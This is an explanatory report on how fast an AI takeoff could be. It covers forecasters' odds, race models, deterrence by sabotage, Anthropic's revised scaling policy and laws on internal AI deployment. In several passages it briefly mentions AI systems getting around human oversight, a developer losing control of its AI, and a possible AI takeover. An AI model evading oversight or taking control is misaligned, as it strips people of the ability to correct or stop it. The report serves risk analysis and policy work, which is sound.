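### Telling a doubling from an explosion

At twice the old pace, three years of progress take 18 months, which is too slow to count as a hard takeoff. Fitting that progress into six months would require a sixfold speed-up. Whether a doubling leads to a speed-up close to sixfold depends on how much each new round of AI adds to the pace. The table shows three invented cases, with the pace given as a multiple of the old one.

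| Round of better AI | Each round adds half as much as the last | Each round adds the same amount | Each round doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3rd | 2.75 | 4 | 8 |
| 4th | 2.88 | 5 | 16 |

All three cases look the same after the first round. In the first case the pace never goes above 3, while in the third it soon becomes too fast for people to follow. An observer can't tell which case applies from one year of faster progress.

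An earlier acceleration shows how progress can speed up without a feedback loop. METR also tracks models' time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *METR Time Horizons* reports that these horizons grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and have grown about 10-fold a year since, but it forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by adding 9% to its total. Once reinforcement learning uses half, a tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much total compute.

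Several observations would help to separate a temporary boost from the start of an explosion:

| What to watch | Temporary boost | Start of an explosion | Evidence in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace over several generations of models | Settles at a new level | Keeps rising | About one year of data |
| Pace when compute and staff stop growing | Levels off or falls | Still rises | No public test |
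| Gain in research productivity per index point | Stays below 15% | Stays above 15% | About 9%, and rising |
| AI's part in the research | Assists people | Completes whole projects and chooses the next ones | Mostly assists |
| Time from one generation to the next | Stays about the same | Keeps shrinking | Unclear |

The second observation would be the most informative because it directly tests whether acceleration is self-sustaining. A company could run a small version by keeping one research team's staff and chips fixed for several generations of models and checking whether the team's progress still speeds up as the AI improves.

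The time between generations is harder to determine. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, but a company can train several models in parallel, so these count as three cycles of the feedback loop only if each model helped build the next.

A change in AI's role might show up sooner. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could nearly automate it by the end of that year. If Claude is still mainly an assistant by then, that would be evidence against an explosion being under way.

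Outsiders may see any of these signs late, because companies use new models internally before they release them. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. By the time METR published the review on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

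## What odds do experts and forecasters give?

In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers typically gave a 10% to 20% chance of very rapid progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Some specialists who model the feedback loop give much higher odds. Davidson and Houlden, for example, put a 60% chance on at least three years of AI progress happening in one year. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the forecasters were answering different questions. Some considered all technology and others only AI, some gave odds for a set deadline, and some assumed that nobody would slow the research down.

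### What AI researchers said in 2023

The survey figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. A different group of about 300 people answered each of three questions about an intelligence explosion.

The first group read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Of the 299 people who judged the argument, 29% thought it likely to be broadly correct, 24% put the chance at about even, and 47% thought it unlikely. The average probability was about 44%, using the midpoint of each band of answers.

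The other two groups had to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second group's median answer was a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. The third group gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty.

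Most of these researchers seem to have expected a large speed-up that would take longer than two years to arrive. But their odds are difficult to apply to a hard takeoff, because the questions in the first two groups were about technology as a whole. AI research could become ten times as fast while new medicines still had to go through clinical trials. The starting point in the second and third groups also comes late. Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2030, but robots can't do every manual job until 2036. A hard takeoff could begin and end between those dates, and a researcher who expected that might still give low odds of a further speed-up after 2036.

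AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results more than 18 months later, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task had moved from 2047 to 2042. For the similar-sounding milestone of automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Both forecasts concern when machines will reach these milestones, not how fast takeoff will be.

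### The 25 interviews

In a smaller study that has had more press attention, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026).

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that all but two of the 25 researchers interviewed "were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating, about an intelligence explosion" as the natural result of automating AI research. The two exceptions disliked the term. Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 14 were comfortable discussing an explosion but also had doubts about one. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

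Field and colleagues also defined an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that produces exponential growth in AI capabilities, but didn't say how fast the growth had to be. Someone who expected AI capabilities to keep doubling every two years without human help could accept that definition and still expect a soft takeoff.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers in 2025 and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The sample wasn't random, as they found seven of the 25 through searches for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They also looked for dissenting views, and they make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how common each view is. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a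 clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough.

### A panel with a deadline

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question much closer to the speed of takeoff. In a pilot survey, they asked eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting events of all kinds) whether effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts both larger training runs and better algorithms, so using twice the compute twice as efficiently is a fourfold increase.

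The specialists' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' answer rose to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed, at 20.5%. Much of the original gap therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would become that capable in time.

These odds are low partly because of the deadline. The two years had to end before 2029, so they had to start by the beginning of 2027. A forecaster certain of a hard takeoff in 2030 should have answered close to 0%. METR considers the results only suggestive because the sample was tiny and individual answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

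The two groups disagreed even more about the effects of fast progress. The survey covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year. The superforecasters gave each event less than a 0.5% chance, while the specialists gave each more than 18%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

### Specialists' forecasts

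In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave his own odds on how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Assuming AI can do all of them by 2100, he gave a 25% chance that the transition would take less than a year, 50% less than three years, and 80% less than ten.

When he counted only tasks within AI research and development, the same three figures fell to 10%, 30% and 70%. He was describing the same future both times, but the first set is higher because the economy-wide period starts later, when AI is already speeding up the research.

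The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes the most frequently revised forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. They all forecast that, without a large deliberate slowdown, a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

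The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He worries that some people are overreacting to METR's study, and says reports from Anthropic and OpenAI had already made much of its message clear. He also says that Christiano, long the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff, has changed his tone and now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano has called for a pause.

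Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI could do 90% of knowledge jobs, and a 50% chance that it would then take less than ten years for AI to do half of those jobs in practice. It gives no odds for the speed of recursive self-improvement. Its author says he doesn't know how fast that will go and doesn't think anyone else does, since it could fizzle out for lack of compute or "go vertical".

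### The odds side by side

| Who and when | Event | Conditions | Odds | Would it be a hard takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 (299 researchers) | The argument that technology could progress over ten times as fast in under five years is broadly correct | AI does nearly all research and development | Median between 41% and 60% | Yes, if AI speeds up as much as other technology |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (298 researchers) | Technological progress speeds up dramatically, e.g. tenfold | Within 2 years (30 years) of machines beating people at every task | 20% (80%) | Yes, with the same proviso |
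| AI Impacts, 2023 (282 researchers) | Machines are vastly better than people at all professions | Within 2 years (30 years) of the same point | 10% (60%) | Unclear |
| METR, 2025 (8 specialists) | Effective compute grows as much in two years as it did in 2018–2024 | Before 2029 | 20% | Borderline |
| METR, 2025 (10 superforecasters) | The same | Before 2029 | 8% | Borderline |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI goes from 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks in under 1 year (3 years) | AI can do every cognitive task by 2100 | 25% (50%) | Unclear |
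| Davidson, 2023 | The same, for tasks in AI research and development | The same | 10% (30%) | Unclear |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | At least 3 years (10 years) of AI progress in one year | AI can replace a company's researchers, and nobody pauses | 60% (20%) | Borderline (yes) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" | Not a forecast of speed |
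| Zvi, November 2026 | The same | No collective slowdown | Under 50% | Not a forecast of speed |

A tenfold speed-up is clearly a hard takeoff, while three years of progress in one year is borderline. Davidson and Houlden gave a 41% chance to three years of progress within four months, the forecast that most closely matches "years of progress in months".

Davidson's odds don't translate into odds of a hard or soft takeoff because his measure of takeoff ends before the step to superintelligence. He expected that step to take less than a year if nobody slowed down, so he can expect a three-year takeoff by his measure and still think a hard takeoff likely.

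According to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the AI Futures Project's model at the end of 2025 had typical dates of May 2031 for AI that can do nearly all software development unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence. The gap is a little over three years, but part of it comes before AI can do the rest of AI research. The gap between the typical dates can also differ from the typical time between the two milestones, and the dates alone don't show whether scenarios in which automated coding arrives late also tend to have fast takeoffs.

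### Same beliefs, opposite odds

Two forecasters can agree about everything and still seem to be on opposite sides. Suppose both believe that:

- there is a 50% chance that AI automates AI research before 2031;
- if it does, there is a 50% chance that companies and governments let the research run at full speed;
- at full speed, there is an 80% chance of a hard takeoff, while any deliberate slowdown would make it soft.

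The first forecaster gives an 80% chance of a hard takeoff once AI automates research, if nobody holds it back. The second gives a 20% chance that a hard takeoff will begin before 2031. The second forecaster gets this by multiplying a 50% chance that AI automates research before 2031, a 50% chance that nobody then holds it back, and an 80% chance of a hard takeoff if both happen. Given automation before 2031, but without assuming that nobody holds it back, the second forecaster's estimate would be 40%.

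Some of the disagreement in the table could have the same source. METR's specialists gave a 20% chance to roughly the pace of progress that Davidson and Houlden gave 60%. If the specialists thought AI had a one in three chance of automating research early enough to meet the deadline, and no chance of such a pace otherwise, a 60% chance given that automation would become 20% overall. Nobody knows whether they reasoned this way, but without such a breakdown we can't conclude from the two numbers that one group is more sceptical about the feedback loop.

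### How good is the track record?

Forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than they once did. Portfolio reports that the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave 2061 as the date when machines would outperform people at every task, while the latest survey gave 2042. Sarma and colleagues describe a larger shift on the forecasting site Metaculus, where estimates of the time until AI systems pass certain tests fell from about 50 years to about five.

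These revisions mean that forecasters now think their predecessors were too cautious, but they don't prove it, because the milestone hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities to trust. Shorter-range predictions provide better evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

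Forecasts have also erred in the other direction. Around the start of 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030". By April, his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier, and in November the group returned to 2027 for an AI that could replace the researchers as well. Publishing each revision is good practice, but when a forecast moves this much in a year, the exact year it gives shouldn't carry much weight.

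More importantly, forecasters' record at predicting dates is weak evidence about what happens after AI takes over the research. Someone who expected a benchmark result five years later than it came misjudged how fast people and their tools would improve AI. That error doesn't show whether the returns to research effort, r, are above or below 1.

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up research have faced only an early test. Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 looks too low compared with METR's estimate for Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research by as much as the *AI 2027* scenario projected for five months later. Both comparisons rest on METR's estimate, which is uncertain and covers only one company. They also concern AI that mostly assists people, so they don't show what will happen when it replaces them.

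### Who has a stake in the answer?

Company leaders have a financial interest in convincing people that AI will progress quickly. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction of AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Some people Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies.

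The white paper by Chan and colleagues has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and academics including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they call such an explosion far from certain and want governments to be able to pause or slow the automation of AI research.

Academics have incentives too. One told Field and colleagues that raising such scenarios at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. Groups that study AI risk depend on donors who take fast takeoff seriously. One such group is famous for the *AI 2027* scenario, and some of its reputation depends on the date being right.

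Company staff see evidence that outsiders can't, so ignoring them would lose information, but their share of the samples varies widely. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, so it probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less. In the interview study, 11 of the 25 people worked or had worked at a leading company. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. That would remove one source of bias, but independent forecasters would still need access to the companies' internal data.

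## Does competition make a hard takeoff likelier?

Competition probably makes a hard takeoff more likely, mainly because a company or country that fears losing its lead is less willing to stop and test its systems. But competition also makes sudden jumps in capability rarer, because rivals tend to use each improvement as soon as they can. Rivals can't change the returns to research effort, so competition affects whether anyone slows a takeoff down more than it affects how fast one could go.

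### More chips, more research, fewer stops

Rivalry gives companies a reason to buy chips before a competitor does. Chan and colleagues report that leading AI companies are investing a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Companies would invest some of that money even without rivals, because customers buy AI products.

Extra spending mostly makes takeoff start sooner. Chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff lasting months would have to run on chips that companies already owned. A larger stock would support more automated researchers from the start, but competition also divides that stock. Suppose five companies own equal shares of the chips, and the speed of software progress is proportional to the amount of parallel research raised to the power λ, where λ is 0.6. A single company with all the chips would then improve its software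 about 2.6 times (5^0.6) as fast as each of the five working separately. For a given number of chips, a monopoly could therefore have a faster takeoff than a race.

Companies can also move chips from customers to research. A company that used 30% of them for research could more than triple that share overnight by turning all its customers away. With λ at 0.6, its software would then improve about twice as fast. Commercial competition discourages this, because customers pay for the next batch of chips and would go to a rival. A company would do it only if it thought the research race mattered more than sales, which is more plausible close to a takeoff.

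The pressure to skip tests could matter just as much. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to train and another three to test before it can work on its successor. If each generation brings as much progress as used to take a year, a company that skips the tests makes four years' worth of progress in a year instead of two.

Even developers who want to be careful will disagree about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the least cautious developer may then determine the outcome for everybody, a problem known as the "unilateralist's curse". If ten developers judge a risky system independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one will is 65%.

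### Why many competitors could make jumps rarer

A compute overhang is less likely to build up in a crowded market, where somebody can profit from any idle chips or unused methods. If researchers found a 10% improvement every month, one of several competing AI companies would probably release each improvement soon after finding it. A lone developer that saved them up for a yearly release would make its public system about three times as good in a single day.

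Improvements also spread between competitors as staff change jobs, researchers publish and companies study one another's products. This supports Christiano's argument that a slightly worse system will come before any transformative one. It could also slow the start of a takeoff, because it would leave automated researchers fewer easy improvements to find.

This argument is more about how smooth a takeoff would be than how fast, and it depends on companies releasing what they find. In a software intelligence explosion, the best systems would do their most important work inside the companies, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make developers more secretive. Developers release improvements when they compete for customers, but they have a reason to hide them if they are competing for military or political dominance.

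### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams would give up in a race that only one of them can win. It does not model the speed of takeoff, so its results are relevant to speed only if the precautions that teams skip would have taken time, as months of testing would.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu) and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is low, teams differ little in capability, so a team can easily overtake a more capable one by taking more risk.

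Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

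Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon). Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when:

s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams would each choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

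Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of these formulas with enmity set to 0.5.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
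| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With enmity at 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 if its lead is 0.25, but only 0.1 if its lead is 0.05. AI companies can compare released models on public benchmarks, so they are probably closer to the case of public capabilities than to complete ignorance, though they know less about one another's unreleased models.

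Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They admit that keeping capabilities secret could make trust harder to build. A merger removes a reason to skip tests, but it also concentrates the chips in one project, which is a drawback if the aim is a slower takeoff. They also assume in their model that safety always reduces a team's chance of winning. That assumption is weaker for ordinary commercial AI, because customers may prefer a reliable product.

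### How a takeoff widens a lead

A takeoff would also intensify the race, because a short lead would matter much more. Suppose followers trail the leader by four months, the lag Epoch AI gave for open models (models that anyone can download) in May 2026. If the leader starts progressing ten times as fast and the followers stay four months behind, its lead grows from four months of progress at today's pace to as much as 40 months.

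The gap would reach the full 40 months only after the leader had kept up the tenfold pace for four months, and would be smaller while the pace was still rising. In the earlier example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, software progress takes about 17 months to become ten times as fast. When the leader reached that pace, a follower four months behind on the same path would be about four and a half doublings behind, or 20 months of progress at today's pace. The leader's software would be about 23 times as good as the follower's, whereas a four-month lead today makes it less than twice as good.

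Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals that expected this might attack first or threaten to.

However, the followers might not stay four months behind. If AI also made copying ten times as fast, they would reach the leader's current position in 12 days, and the gap would still equal only four months of progress at today's pace. But copying depends partly on things that AI may speed up less than research, such as hiring the leader's staff or buying enough chips. If so, the gap would grow, but by less than tenfold.

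People also disagree about whether a soft takeoff could give one actor a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The economic argument against this possibility is that a project would need a large share of the world's output, computing power or some other crucial resource, and gradual progress gives rivals time to keep their own shares.

The opposing argument, drawn from political history, is that a small group can gain enormous power without starting from a technological lead. In 1920 Adolf Hitler had almost no share of the world's resources, and twenty years later he controlled much of Europe. But he did it by taking over a large state, and a coalition with more resources eventually defeated him. The example is better evidence that a soft takeoff could dangerously concentrate power than that it could produce a permanent winner.

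A technological lead may not last, either. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect spies to steal any advantage. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, a country far behind in AI could still deter an attack.

### When governments think they can sprint

Governments may cooperate on AI only as long as human-level AI seems distant. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that this could change abruptly once a crash programme to build it looks feasible.

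Levin and Maas compare AI with nuclear physics. In 1932 no amount of money would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet divided the problem into parts that engineers could work on separately. By 1942 scientists had done so, and more money could speed up the Manhattan Project. Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage in AI the "runway".

Until then, a state gains little by abandoning cooperation. Once it believes it has reached the runway, it faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. A government might also start sprinting before it is sure that would work, reasoning that if it can sprint, so can its rival.

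The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of US output at their peak, a share that Levin and Maas put at roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. They considered a programme of that size effectively beyond private companies. No AI laboratory then had a multibillion-dollar yearly budget, which they took as a sign that the field was still some way from the "runway", the point at which money can buy progress towards human-level AI. Private companies have since raised their spending past the scale of Manhattan and Apollo. By Levin and Maas's test, investors now believe the field has reached the runway, though investors can be wrong.

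A successful sprint, as Levin and Maas define it, would compress more than a decade of work into three and a half to eight years. Takeoff would start sooner and governments would be in a worse position when it came, but the sprint alone wouldn't be a hard takeoff.

Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission reporting to the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI. They think a race to build it would be dangerous because the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and the winner might lose control of the AI. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a war there could also interrupt a takeoff by cutting off new hardware.

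Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that the US government has loosened its own restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in avoiding regulation. But China could start racing because it believes the United States already is. Public behaviour is also limited evidence, because a government would want to hide such a programme.

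### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt, through means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If the threat worked, no government would let its researchers run a takeoff at full speed, because a rival would wreck the project before it finished.

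A government would have to detect the takeoff in time. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only narrow the speed-up to between about 1.3-fold and 3-fold. A foreign intelligence service would probably have less complete data, and its government might have to decide whether to commit an act of war. The government would have years to watch a soft takeoff but might have only weeks in a hard one, so it would be tempted to strike on weak evidence.

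Rendall and colleagues also argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and that cyberattacks may not stop a large programme. Because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, they find it hard to imagine either country bombing the other's data centres over research that looks harmless. Either country might still take that risk if a rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

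The critics they cite include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has looked at what would have to change for the threat to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Even a credible threat could backfire if it led governments to hide their research or spread it over many sites, because outsiders would then find it harder to see a takeoff coming.

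Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't favour an unrestrained race. They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

### A promise to pause, if ahead

A lead could also help a developer slow down. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race ahead so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead to work on safety during an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China wouldn't attack first. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

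Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a company. Under the version of October 2024, Anthropic had committed itself not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes its commitments to delay depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
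| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row covers the case that the other three leave out, in which competition is most dangerous. Anthropic gives competition as the reason for the change. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

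Another reason was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the change in *responsible scaling policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers didn't.

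In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. He finds the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong.

The change is good evidence that competition makes companies less willing to promise a pause. It is weaker evidence about whether they will pause, and some companies did pause work in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) includes a statement, first added in April, that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. That leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement at the time, when pressure from rivals may be greatest.

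Even if a company with a four-month lead keeps its promise, it can stop for only about four months before a rival that keeps going catches up. During a takeoff, that lead may amount to 40 months of progress at today's pace, but the leader still gets only four months to test its systems, because the rival is speeding up too.

The commitments in the first two rows could soon apply. The July version treats Anthropic's models as highly capable if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has doubled, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and continuing the trend would probably bring further acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, comes close to meeting the second test. But Anthropic's lead would oblige it to wait only if it had clear evidence that no rival would soon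 have a similar model, and that evidence would be hard to find with rivals only a few months behind.

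## What difference do national rules and company commitments make?

National rules and company commitments could turn a hard takeoff into a soft one, but those in place in late 2026 are probably too weak to do so. California and the European Union require companies to report some information about the AI they use internally, but neither limits how quickly a company may improve it. OpenAI has twice voluntarily stopped training its most capable models, and resumed within weeks each time. Rules, like competition, mainly affect whether a takeoff goes as fast as it could.

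AI companies will use the systems that would drive a takeoff internally before releasing them to customers. When a company releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and rivals study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model kept for internal use gets none of this scrutiny. It may also be more dangerous than the public version, because staff often use versions that comply with any request, and a company may let such a model edit experimental code or start training runs.

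Governments can't respond to an acceleration unless they can see it begin. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must also prepare their response in advance, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal lawmaking.

Anthropic gave one of the clearest public warnings so far in a stock-market filing before its planned flotation. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who works at OpenAI, describes the filing on his blog, Hyperdimensional. Companies that aren't selling shares to the public don't have to make such a filing.

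### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper compared the main laws in January 2026. New York has since amended its law.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Covers internal use? | Probably, but the boundaries are untested | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | Yes, with the same gap |
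| Routine information about a model kept inside the company | A general description of safety procedures | A confidential risk summary every quarter | The same |
| Reports of serious incidents | At any stage of a model's life | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use". It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think a company that uses AI to develop its next commercial model shouldn't qualify for this exemption. The accompanying code of practice requires a detailed report on a model's abilities only when the developer places the model on the market. A company must update its assessment if a model changes materially, for instance by gaining new tools, but the company decides which changes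 are material.

California's law requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summary doesn't have to include the underlying test results, and the state has no independent way to check it. Before passing the bill, lawmakers made these assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

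Quarterly summaries would also be slow in a takeoff. In the earlier example where software progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months, the last four doublings take about three months, so the company's software could become 16 times as good between one summary and the next.

The final version of New York's law, signed in March 2026, mostly follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It adds a register of large developers, which is useful because a regulator can't question a company it doesn't know about. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department might be able to use this power to define "extensive" internal use without a new law. Unlike California,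 New York doesn't protect employees who report concerns, and they may be the only people who know that a company's summary is misleading.

A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would let federal officials demand a developer's code, training data and models. It would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but the ban would apply only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful automated researcher for years without triggering the ban.

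As Kwon and Casper describe them, none of the three laws in the table requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its models are improving. A regulator could therefore receive every required document and still not know that a takeoff had begun.

### What governments could measure

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report figures that would help show whether an intelligence explosion is likely, whether one has begun, and whether people still control the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to share many of the same figures, such as how they divide their research spending.

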